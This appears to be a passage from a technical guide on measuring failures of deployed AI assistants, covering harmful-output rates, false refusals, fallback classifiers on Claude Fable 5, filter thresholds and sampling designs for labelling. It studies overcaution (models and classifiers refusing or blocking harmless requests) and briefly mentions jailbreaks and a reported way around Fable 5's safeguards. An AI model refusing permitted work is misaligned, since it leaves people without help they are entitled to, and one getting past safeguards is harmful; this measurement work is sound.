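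The two figures don't contradict each other, because overall failures depend on how common hard requests are. If a share *q* of traffic resembles the hard prompts and fails at rate *h*, while the rest fails at rate *e*, the overall rate is

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

With *h* = 17.8% and *e* = 0, an overall rate of 0.056% implies that hard prompts make up about 0.3% of traffic. Suppose a new version halves *h* but starts producing insults in 0.05% of ordinary conversations. A test made only of hard prompts would miss the new fault, and its score would rise from 0.822 to 0.911 even though the overall rate had risen to about 0.078%.

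The two measures moved in opposite directions in OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on hard prompts about sexual content, scoring 0.948 against 0.944. But OpenAI predicted from replayed ordinary conversations that disallowed sexual content would increase by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. This was one of only two statistically significant changes, and the evidence for it is modest. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so among ten categories with no real change, about one could pass the test by chance.

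In August, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The updated model scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced, but online experiments found no increase in undesirable responses.

Like the factual errors that users flag, hard prompts exaggerate progress when the developer chooses them because the old model failed on them. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the score on new mental-health prompts rose from 0.273 to 0.926 within two months. The update included work with more than 170 mental-health experts, so part of that gain is probably real.

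Readers cannot safely compare estimates from one system card with those in the next. OpenAI forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5 and about 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol three months later, but it had changed its replay software so much that it calls the older estimates incomparable. When it ran both models through the new software, they produced about the same amount of disallowed content on average. GPT-5.5's hate score on hard prompts also changed, from 0.868 to 1.000, after OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests. The scores for three earlier models in the same table row are identical to those in the previous card, so the row probably mixes old and new measurements.

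### Produced, shown and weighted by severity

Both of OpenAI's evaluations measure the model's output before any filtering, and OpenAI expects users to see less disallowed output than the model produces. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in August, did worse than its predecessor on hard prompts about sexual content (0.914 against 0.970), and OpenAI relied on an additional safeguard to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

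The retailer needs to measure both the produced rate, which is the share of responses that break the policy as the model wrote them, and the shown rate, which is the share that break it and reach a customer. The trace must hold the model's original text as well as the apology that replaced it so that the retailer can measure the produced rate. If text appears on the screen as the model writes, a response that the filter stops halfway may still count toward the shown rate.

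Suppose the retailer installs a new model and a new filter. The table gives the true number of violations among 200,000 responses on a day before the change and a day after it.

| Severity | Produced before | Shown before | Produced after | Shown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rude | 80 | 40 | 110 | 22 |
| 2, demeaning | 18 | 9 | 24 | 8 |
| 3, dangerous | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 140 | 34 |

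The produced rate rises from 0.05% to 0.07%, so the new model is worse. The shown rate falls from 0.025% to 0.017%, because the new filter catches more of the rude responses. A team that watched only the shown rate would call the release a success, although customers saw four dangerous responses instead of one.

A severity-weighted rate shows this. The retailer gives each level a weight, adds up the weights of the violations shown and divides by the number of responses. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, the total rises from 230 (40 + 90 + 100) to 502 (22 + 80 + 400), or from 1.15 to 2.51 points per 1,000 responses. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the total falls from 61 to 50. The weights express how many rude replies the retailer considers as bad as one threat, and it should choose them before seeing the results.

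The weighted rate is also noisy, since a few cases dominate it. If the true rate of dangerous responses hadn't changed, and five reached customers over the two days, at least four would fall on the second day about 19% of the time. The retailer wouldn't know these counts without a sampling plan designed for rare events. It should chart each severity level separately beside the weighted total, and have someone read every dangerous response it finds without waiting for the rate to change.

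## False refusals: finding harmless requests that were turned away

Counts of harmful output don't include harmless requests that the model or a filter refuses, so the retailer has to look for those separately. Suppose a customer asks which of the shop's drain cleaners she can safely use after bleach. The retailer's policy allows the question, and a good answer could prevent an accident. The assistant can turn her away in five ways.

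| Type | What the customer gets | Where it shows in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | "I can't help with questions about chemicals." | The text |
| Partial answer | A list of drain cleaners, with nothing about bleach | The text, read beside the question |
| Evasive answer | "Safety matters. Always read the label." | The text, read beside the question |
| Block by a separate filter | A fixed apology, or nothing | The filter decision or stop reason |
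| Switch to a weaker model | An answer that may be good or poor | The model served |

Code can count blocks and model switches, but the other three look like ordinary responses.

A refusal rate can depend heavily on whether partial answers count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 requests about protein design to 19 models and used three judge models to sort the responses. Of these, 52.8% were full answers, 15.8% were partial answers, 1.1% were indirect refusals, 29.1% were direct refusals and 1.3% were unresponsive for other reasons. The refusal rate is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if everything short of a full answer does.

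A partial answer is sometimes acceptable. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step severity scale whose second step covers both hedged answers that omit key details and refusals that offer a useful, safe alternative. A customer can act on a safe alternative but not on a hedged answer, so the retailer should label them separately. Some developers train models to give partial answers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to keep its output safe instead of simply choosing between compliance and refusal, and found it substantially more helpful than o3, its refusal-trained predecessor.

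### Was it refused, and should it have been?

To count a false refusal, someone has to decide whether the assistant refused and whether the operator's policy allowed the request. Many researchers find refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 such phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses flagged by the phrase search, 93% were refusals, but the search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. The refusal rate was 28.5% by phrase search and 47% by human labels.

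Keyword matching also flags good answers as refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and goes on to offer advice. This error would be common in customer support, where assistants often apologise while helping, as in "I'm sorry your headphones arrived broken, here is your return label."

Keyword matching does better on standard test sets. On responses to XSTest, an early set of harmless prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with people 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier did so 96.3% of the time. Weidener and colleagues found that a phrase matcher agreed with their three judges on 97.3% of 150 responses. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed. Keywords work when a model refuses in stock phrases, but a model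 update can change those phrases. For example, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Claude Opus 5 more often discusses why a request is a problem, where its predecessor declined flatly. An operator relying on keywords could mistake such a change for a fall in refusals.

The phrases must also match the language of the responses. The detector published with OR-Bench, a later test set, works only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added French and German lists based on model output in those languages. A toxicity classifier can't replace phrase matching, because an evasive answer contains nothing toxic. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that on fine-tuned models, Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer false refusals than phrase matching did.

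A judge with written rules for borderline cases usually works better. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a deflection with no substance as a refusal, because the user has no answer to act on, and labels a request for missing information as ambiguous. The retailer would need the same exception for replies such as "What's your order number?" *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which covers safety testing of deployed applications, says that an operator may have to train a classifier on its own application's refusals.

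Whether the assistant should have refused depends on the operator's policy and the earlier conversation. A retailer's assistant protects privacy by refusing to tell a customer when a neighbour's parcel will arrive, but it makes a mistake if it won't tell her which knife is best for boning a chicken. The retailer can show a judge the request and the policy but not the response, so that a confident refusal doesn't influence the label.

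The retailer should also check the reason the assistant gives for refusing. "I can't see your order" is accurate when the orders system is down, and the retailer should count the response as an outage. If the trace shows that the lookup worked, the assistant turned the customer away for no reason. Weidener and colleagues record one of 16 reasons for each response, which separates claims of inability from appeals to policy.

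### Test sets and published rates

XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts, showed that models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts in ten categories, and its tests of 32 models found that the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Both sets are now of little use for comparing leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) found the classic sets close to saturated on six models.

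RefusalBench uses matched requests instead. Each set of three asks for the same kind of protein-design work, but the target is a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or an especially dangerous organism. The score is

J = (share of highest-risk requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

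A separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests helps to interpret low refusal rates. Amazon Nova Pro refused only 0.6% of the main requests, but it also refused only 9.3% of the harmful ones, so it rarely refuses anything. The score J is more debatable because it rises when a model refuses the highest-risk requests in the main set, which the researchers wrote to have a legitimate research purpose.

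Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports how often four public models refused sensitive prompts that were appropriate to answer. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

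The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, contains safety instructions, which probably explain most of the difference between the columns. But some models also reason before answering in only one of the two configurations. Fable 5 has the lowest rate in one column and the second-lowest in the other.

OpenAI instead plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and is less likely to add judgmental caveats.

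The retailer can't use any of these figures as its own false-refusal rate. Its customers ask about parcels far more often than about the 16 sensitive areas, which would tend to lower the rate, but they may ask about drain cleaner in ways nobody tested. Both developers also ran these tests without the separate filters they use in production, and a filter can block requests that the model would have answered.

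The retailer's own system prompt may matter even more. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on 36 of their requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three other models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that appeals to legal authority made small models refuse more often, not less, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorisation also increased refusals. A retailer that adds "you are authorised to discuss hazardous products" to its prompt should therefore replay old conversations to check that refusals fall.

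### Requests, sessions and the base rate

If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session of *n* harmless requests is 1 − 0.995^*n*. The same filter would therefore affect 2% of the retailer's four-request conversations and 39% of sessions in which a programmer's coding agent makes 100 requests.

False blocks often come in clusters, because the words that triggered one stay in the conversation. A session of 100 requests has 0.5 false blocks on average, so if every affected session had ten, only 5% of sessions would be affected. The retailer should use its traces to count both the falsely blocked requests and the sessions that contain them, since it can't reliably calculate one rate from the other.

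The retailer also needs to know what share of the blocks are mistakes, which depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 0.1% of its 200,000 daily requests are harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. There are then 200 harmful requests and 199,800 harmless ones, and the filter blocks 1,998 of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every harmful request, 1,998 of its 2,198 blocks are mistakes, or 91%. If it catches only half the harmful requests, the share rises to 95%.

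In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share *c* of the harmful requests and a share *b* of the harmless ones, the share of blocks that are mistakes is

*b*(1 − π) / (*b*(1 − π) + *c*π).

To bring the share of mistaken blocks down to half while still catching every harmful request, the filter would have to block only 0.1% of harmless requests, a tenth of its current rate. The filter already lets 99% of harmless requests through, so a high share of mistaken blocks doesn't prove that it is badly made. But because most blocks are mistaken, the retailer shouldn't treat a block as evidence against a customer, for example by suspending the account.

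### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 shows how these measures can differ. The model was unusually capable in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic added classifiers that pass requests in certain areas to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a switch called a fallback. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It told users whenever a fallback occurred.

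Complaints began almost at once. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. Nearly every session on Famulare's account switched models on the first turn, including one where the only input was "hello!" In a small anonymous test, seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on high-school mathematics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The complaints and this small test can't establish an overall rate of false refusals, but the exam results show how much the rate depends on the subject.

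The 5% launch figure and the 0.01% in Anthropic's system card can both be right. The 0.01% is how often the model itself refuses a fixed set of harmless prompts. The 5% is the share of real sessions that trigger a separate classifier, including cases in which the classifier was correct. It also doesn't give the rate per request, which would be 5% if every session had one request, but about 0.05% if every session had 100 and the fallbacks were independent.

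Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the users affected. According to Fortune (2026), the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, then apologised and made the limits visible. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower because people find them harder to work around. Making them visible would therefore cause more false positives for a while. However, users and operators can't count the refusals that hidden safeguards cause.

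On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. After the model returned on July 1, *False Positives* described problems for programmers working in C, C++ and Rust, whose files contained words such as "hook" and "unsafe" (an ordinary Rust keyword).

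Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. The company also acknowledged that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Many of the early complaints were therefore about a deliberate policy, which a more accurate classifier alone would not have changed.

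The safeguards are still broad. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work and doesn't recommend these models for professional biology research.

### Finding these refusals in a trace

When a classifier refuses a request to Fable 5, the developer's application receives the success code 200 and the stop reason `refusal`, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A separate field may name the policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`. The classifier can also stop a response partway through, and the developer should then discard the partial text. Unlike the consumer apps, the developer service passes a refused request to another model only if the developer has set that up.

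When a fallback succeeds, the response carries a marker where one model took over from the other. Counting these markers can understate how many responses came from the weaker model, because Anthropic may send requests in that conversation straight to it for about an hour after the fallback. Those responses have no marker because no model declined the request. If the second request in a ten-request conversation falls back, nine responses may come from the weaker model, but only one is marked. Comparing the model requested with the model served identifies all nine.

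Other details can distort the count:

- If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the customer gets the original refusal. A rise in refusals at busy hours may therefore be a capacity problem.
- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A chemical safety sheet that the search component adds could trigger a block even if the customer asked only about delivery.
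- Monitoring tools may rename the signal. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records a final refusal as `content_filter`, so a search for `refusal` would miss it.
- The switch may be stored apart from the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that people testing Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool had to search separate log events to learn which model had answered.

### Where to set the threshold

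Suppose a loose filter threshold catches 150 of the retailer's 200 daily harmful requests and wrongly blocks 200 harmless ones. A strict threshold catches 190 and wrongly blocks 1,998. The strict threshold stops 40 more harmful requests but adds 1,798 false refusals, or about 45 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worth choosing only if missing a harmful request is more than about 45 times as bad as turning away a harmless one.

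The same reasoning applies to a single request. If a missed harm costs *M* and a false refusal costs *B*, the filter should block when the probability of harm exceeds

*B* / (*B* + *M*).

With *M* = 50 and *B* = 1, that is about 2%. If *M* is a million, it is one in a million, and hardly any question about pathogens would pass. Anthropic argued similarly for its biology safeguards, saying that misuse could be catastrophic. The company blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls these a "safety margin". The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), because a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin and nothing truly dangerous.

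Anthropic adds that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology. Fallback strengthens the case for a strict threshold, since a weaker answer is better for the user than no answer. If fallback reduces *B* from 1 to 0.2, the 2% threshold falls to 0.4%. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

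One argument for a looser threshold is that doctors, biology students and security staff far outnumber attackers, and a broad filter most affects those whose legitimate work uses the same vocabulary. Weidener and colleagues point out that in an automated research pipeline, one refusal can stop the whole job. A block also prevents little harm if the same help is available elsewhere. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic still blocked the technique, which affected some programmers doing ordinary work.

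The looser setting is easier to justify for most of the retailer's traffic, because a rude reply or a question about bleach can't cause a catastrophe. The retailer may still want a strict threshold for a few categories, such as requests for another customer's address.

Better classifiers can ease the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports nearly the same coverage of harmful cybersecurity requests as Fable 5, with far fewer blocks on defensive coding. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. If false refusals fall after an update, the operator should therefore check whether the filter became more accurate or the policy changed, and whether more harmful requests now get through.

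## Choosing which conversations to examine

A simple random sample, in which every response has the same chance of selection, is the retailer's best starting point for choosing which of its 200,000 daily responses to label. Software can give each response a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the responses whose number is below 0.01, about 2,000 a day.

### How many labels a random sample needs

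If a share *p* of *n* labelled responses are failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This assumes that the labels are correct, and labelling mistakes need a separate correction. With 2,000 labels and a failure rate of 1%, the sample contains about 20 failures and the margin is 0.44 percentage points, so the retailer can say that the rate is probably between 0.56% and 1.44%. A company with 20 million responses a day would get the same margin from 2,000 labels, because precision depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the share of traffic they cover. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

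Rare failures are much harder to measure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 labeled conversations contains two failures on average, and about one such sample in seven contains none. The formula is also unreliable when failures are this few. For a sample with two failures, it gives a range from −0.04% to 0.24%, but a failure rate can't be negative. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 0.01% to 0.36%, which is 24 to about 720 failures a day at the retailer.

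The precision of an estimated failure rate depends more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of conversations labeled. With *k* failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*k* of the estimate, which is 44% for 20 failures and 20% for 100. Finding 100 failures requires labeling about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations if 1% of them fail, and about 100,000 if 0.1% fail.

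A sample with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as the launch test of 1,000 prompts did. At 95% confidence, the limit for a sample of *n* responses is about 3/*n*, because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If 2,000 responses contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 300 failures a day. Sheahan and Carroll used the same arithmetic for their 100,000 WildChat conversations, where a misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

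One case is not enough to estimate a rate. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably measuring an event with a probability of about one in 100,000 may take around a million samples. That is five days of the retailer's entire traffic, and it would contain about ten cases. The paper proposes having the model write many responses and, partway through, shifting computation towards the unfinished ones that are most informative about the rare event. This could help in tests before a release, but it can't help the retailer choose among conversations that have already taken place.

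Reviewers often need the whole conversation to judge one response, so the retailer might pick 500 conversations and label all four responses in each. Because failures tend to cluster within conversations, those 2,000 labels are less informative than 2,000 labels from separate conversations. If the correlation between responses in the same conversation is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the labels are about as informative as 1,050 independent ones. This approach can still be worthwhile if reading the conversation takes most of the reviewers' time, but the retailer must then calculate the margin of error from differences between conversations.

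### Stratified sampling

The retailer can get more failures into its sample by using what it already knows about each response. Suppose lightweight checks that run on all traffic, such as an entailment model and a toxicity classifier, flag 2% of responses, and that 20% of flagged responses fail, compared with 0.05% of the rest. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups like these, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The table compares two ways to allocate 1,000 labels.

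| Group | Responses a day | Failures a day | Labels, simple random sample | Labels, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 800 | about 20 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 196,000 | 98 | about 980 | 500 |

The overall failure rate is 898 in 200,000, or 0.449%. To estimate it from a stratified sample, the retailer multiplies each group's failure rate *p_h* by the group's share of traffic *W_h* and adds the results. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

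√( Σ_h *W_h*² *p_h*(1 − *p_h*) / *n_h* ),

where *n_h* is the number of labels in group *h*. A simple random sample has a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, and the even split cuts it to 0.10. A simple random sample would need about 4,100 labels to do as well. The gain arises because 89% of the failures are in the flagged group, and the simple random sample examines only about 20 responses there.

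The best possible split, with 267 labels in the flagged group and 733 in the other, would give a standard error of 0.095 points. Finding that split requires knowing the failure rates beforehand, but an even split gives nearly the same standard error without that knowledge.

If flagged responses failed no more often than the others, splitting the labels evenly between the two groups would raise the standard error to 0.29 points, because half the labels would come from 2% of the traffic. This could easily happen when the same flags are used for all four failures, since a toxicity score is a poor guide to whether a refund was real. The retailer may need different strata for each kind of failure.

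Even with a good flag, the unflagged group can make the reported interval unreliable. Its 500 labeled responses include 0.25 failures on average, so 78% of the time they include none. The usual formula then gives this group a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. If 20% of the flagged responses in the sample are failures, the retailer will report an overall rate of 0.40%, give or take 0.07 percentage points. Nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contain the true rate only about 76% of the time.

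The rule for zero failures gives a more realistic answer. Finding no failures in 500 labeled unflagged responses is compatible with a failure rate of 0.6% in that group, or almost 1,200 missed failures a day, so the overall rate could be close to 1%. If the retailer pools a week of labels and finds no failures in 3,500 unflagged responses, the upper limit for that group falls to about 0.09%. The retailer could also move labels from the flagged group to the unflagged one if it cares more about failures its checks don't catch than about a narrow interval.

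### Weighted sampling

Dividing traffic into two groups throws away information, because a response that barely triggers a flag gets the same treatment as one with the highest possible score. In weighted sampling, each response has its own probability of selection, which rises with its score. The estimate then has to undo the favouritism. If the retailer makes *m* draws from *N* responses and picks response *i* with probability *p_i* on each draw, it estimates the failure rate as

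(1/*m*) Σ_i *y_i* / (*N p_i*),

where *y_i* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A response that was ten times as likely as average to enter the sample counts as a tenth of a failure, and one that was half as likely counts as two.

Weighted sampling finds more failures, but a few that it was unlikely to select can make the estimate unstable. Suppose 1,000 draws find 30 failures with a weight of 0.1 each and one, less likely to be drawn, with a weight of 2. The estimated failure rate is (3 + 2)/1,000, or 0.5%. If the draws had missed that one failure, the estimate would have been 0.3%.

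Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used this method every day for more than a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report. The company wants to know what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy. A post that a million people saw should therefore count for more than one that nobody saw. Pinterest gives post *j* the weight

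*w_j* = *C_j*^ν (*s_j*^γ + ε),

where *C_j* is the number of views that day and *s_j* is a risk score from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant ε ensures that even a post with a negligible score has some chance. Dividing each weight by the sum of all weights gives the selection probability. In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1.

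For each post, the software draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(*U*)/*w_j*, where *w_j* is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, so it doesn't have to hold the day's tens of millions of posts in memory. Posts with large weights usually get small results, so they are more likely to stay. A language model then labels the selected posts under a written policy, and the estimate is the reweighted number of views of violating posts divided by the reweighted number of all views.

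Pinterest uses the risk score only to choose which posts to examine, never as a label. If the score model gets worse, the estimate stays centred on the true rate but becomes less precise. Dobi and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 300,000 invented posts and 10,000 labels. When they severely degraded the scores, the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, while the confidence interval became 63% wider. Pinterest also runs the old and new versions side by side whenever it updates the score model. It has seen modest changes in the width of the interval but no jumps in the rate.

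With the same number of labels, weighting by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations were. The saving in labels is proportionally smaller than the rise in the share of violations. In the simulation, that share rose nearly fourfold, from 0.5% to 1.9%, and the interval narrowed by 46%. Narrowing the interval that much by adding labels alone would have taken about 3.4 times as many.

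The table shows that more aggressive weighting (higher γ) was counterproductive in the simulation. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative. It equals (Σ*a_i*)²/Σ*a_i*², where *a_i* is how much draw *i* counts in the estimate.

| γ | Effective sample size, of 10,000 labels | Width of the interval, compared with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 10,000 | 1.9 |
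| 1 | 4,300 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.85 |
| 4 | about 100 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was wider than with no risk weighting. For posts with equal views, one scoring 0.9 is nine times as likely to be sampled as one scoring 0.1 when γ is 1, and 6,561 times as likely when γ is 4. Violations with low scores are therefore rarely sampled, but when one is, it dominates the estimate.

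Effective sample size alone is not a reliable guide. It fell by four-fifths between γ = 1 and γ = 2 while the interval still narrowed, and it barely changed when the scores got worse and the interval widened. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violations in the sample. For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend trying γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, then using the smallest value that finds enough violations.

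Most of this design works for model responses. A support answer normally has one reader, so the term for views drops out and the weight becomes *s*^γ + ε. The retailer can still sample responses by score, store each response's sampling probability in the trace and reweight afterwards. It should also give unscored responses the day's median score, as Pinterest does for posts that have no score yet. Otherwise, responses that the entailment model failed to score during an outage would be missing from the sample.

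One sample can also be used to calculate several rates. Pinterest stores how many of a post's views came from each country and each part of the app, then calculates separate rates from the same labels. The retailer could do this for languages, topics and prompt versions, but it has fewer labels to divide. Pinterest's examples use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. If German customers account for 5% of the retailer's traffic, about 50 of 1,000 labels will come from their conversations, unless their scores are unusually high.

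The retailer may not see the same sixfold to elevenfold gains, because Pinterest has mature classifiers for the policies it measures, while the retailer has no comparable score for false promises about refunds or for evasive answers. The retailer can protect against an unreliable score by drawing some responses uniformly at random. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which uses weighted sampling to estimate very low error rates in language models, calls this defensive sampling. If a fifth of the draws are uniform, no response can count for more than five times its normal weight. The uniform draws also give the retailer a rough second estimate that doesn't depend on the score.

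### Combining strata and weights

With weighted sampling alone, the number of draws from each part of the traffic varies by chance, so a sample might contain too few questions about returns one day and too many the next. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, remove that source of error by combining weighted sampling with stratification. Their procedure, developed at Amazon, divides the traffic into strata and allocates labels to each in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, it draws by score and reweights the results. It then averages the estimates from the strata, weighted by their shares of traffic.

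Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets with known answers. The table shows some of their results as relative efficiency, which is roughly how many labels on randomly chosen examples it takes to match one label used by the method.

| Dataset and number of labels | True error rate | Strata only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
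| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.5% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.9% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Company data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data, 2,500 | 0.44% | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The company data are the closest to the retailer's situation, with a similar failure rate and 342,035 cases. There, 500 labels chosen by the combined method were about as useful as 3,200 random ones. In the breast cancer data, the scores were so poor that weighting alone did worse than random sampling, but adding strata corrected this.

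With 2,500 labels on the company data, the combined method did no better than weighting alone, and on a smaller set of digits with 80 labels it did clearly worse (2.20 against 3.44). The combined method gives each stratum a proportional share of the labels, so it can't move labels to the strata where failures are concentrated. It beats weighting alone only when removing the variation between strata helps more than this restriction hurts. To beat stratified sampling without weights, it has to reduce the variance on average across strata, but not in every one.

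The retailer should therefore stratify by something like topic or assistant version, and use the flag to raise a response's weight within each stratum. If the strata were flagged and unflagged responses, the proportional rule would assign only 20 of 1,000 labels to the flagged group and lose most of the gain from the even split. On the company data, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro stratified by predicted class and model version.

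An adaptive method, which updates the weights as labels arrive, did better still on MNIST, where each label was as useful as 10 to 13 labels chosen at random. But it requires labelling in several rounds, and it usually did worse than the fixed design on the breast cancer data. All these tests used classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers and give a confidence score for each choice. Nobody has shown that the gains are as large for free-form text.

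### Ratings, complaints and regenerated answers

Another good place to look for failures is in conversations where customers press thumbs-down, complain to staff or ask the assistant to regenerate an answer. In the earlier example, one in ten of the 2,000 responses that customers marked as unhelpful was a failure, compared with one in 200 of the rest. But the retailer can't use the number of complaints as a measure of the failure rate.

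Let *a* be the share of failures that customers mark as unhelpful, and *b* the share of good responses that they mark. If the failure rate is θ, the share of all responses marked unhelpful is

*a*θ + *b*(1 − θ).

In the example, θ is 0.6%, *a* is about 17% and *b* is about 0.9%, so customers mark 1.00% of responses. If failures doubled to 1.2%, that figure would rise only to 1.09%. It would also rise to 1.09% if failures didn't change but customers marked good responses a tenth more often, perhaps because parcels were late and the assistant correctly told them so. The retailer can't distinguish these two causes without reading responses from the unmarked traffic.

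Ratings are also scarce. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns over nine weeks. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a broader count, which included comments typed into the chat and found feedback in 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to useful feedback, including the difficulty of verifying answers. This difficulty is especially relevant to factual errors, because a customer who doesn't know the returns policy has no reason to object to a 60-day promise.

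Many failures draw no reaction from users. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures, and only 12% were plainly visible. In the most common pattern, the user simply left.

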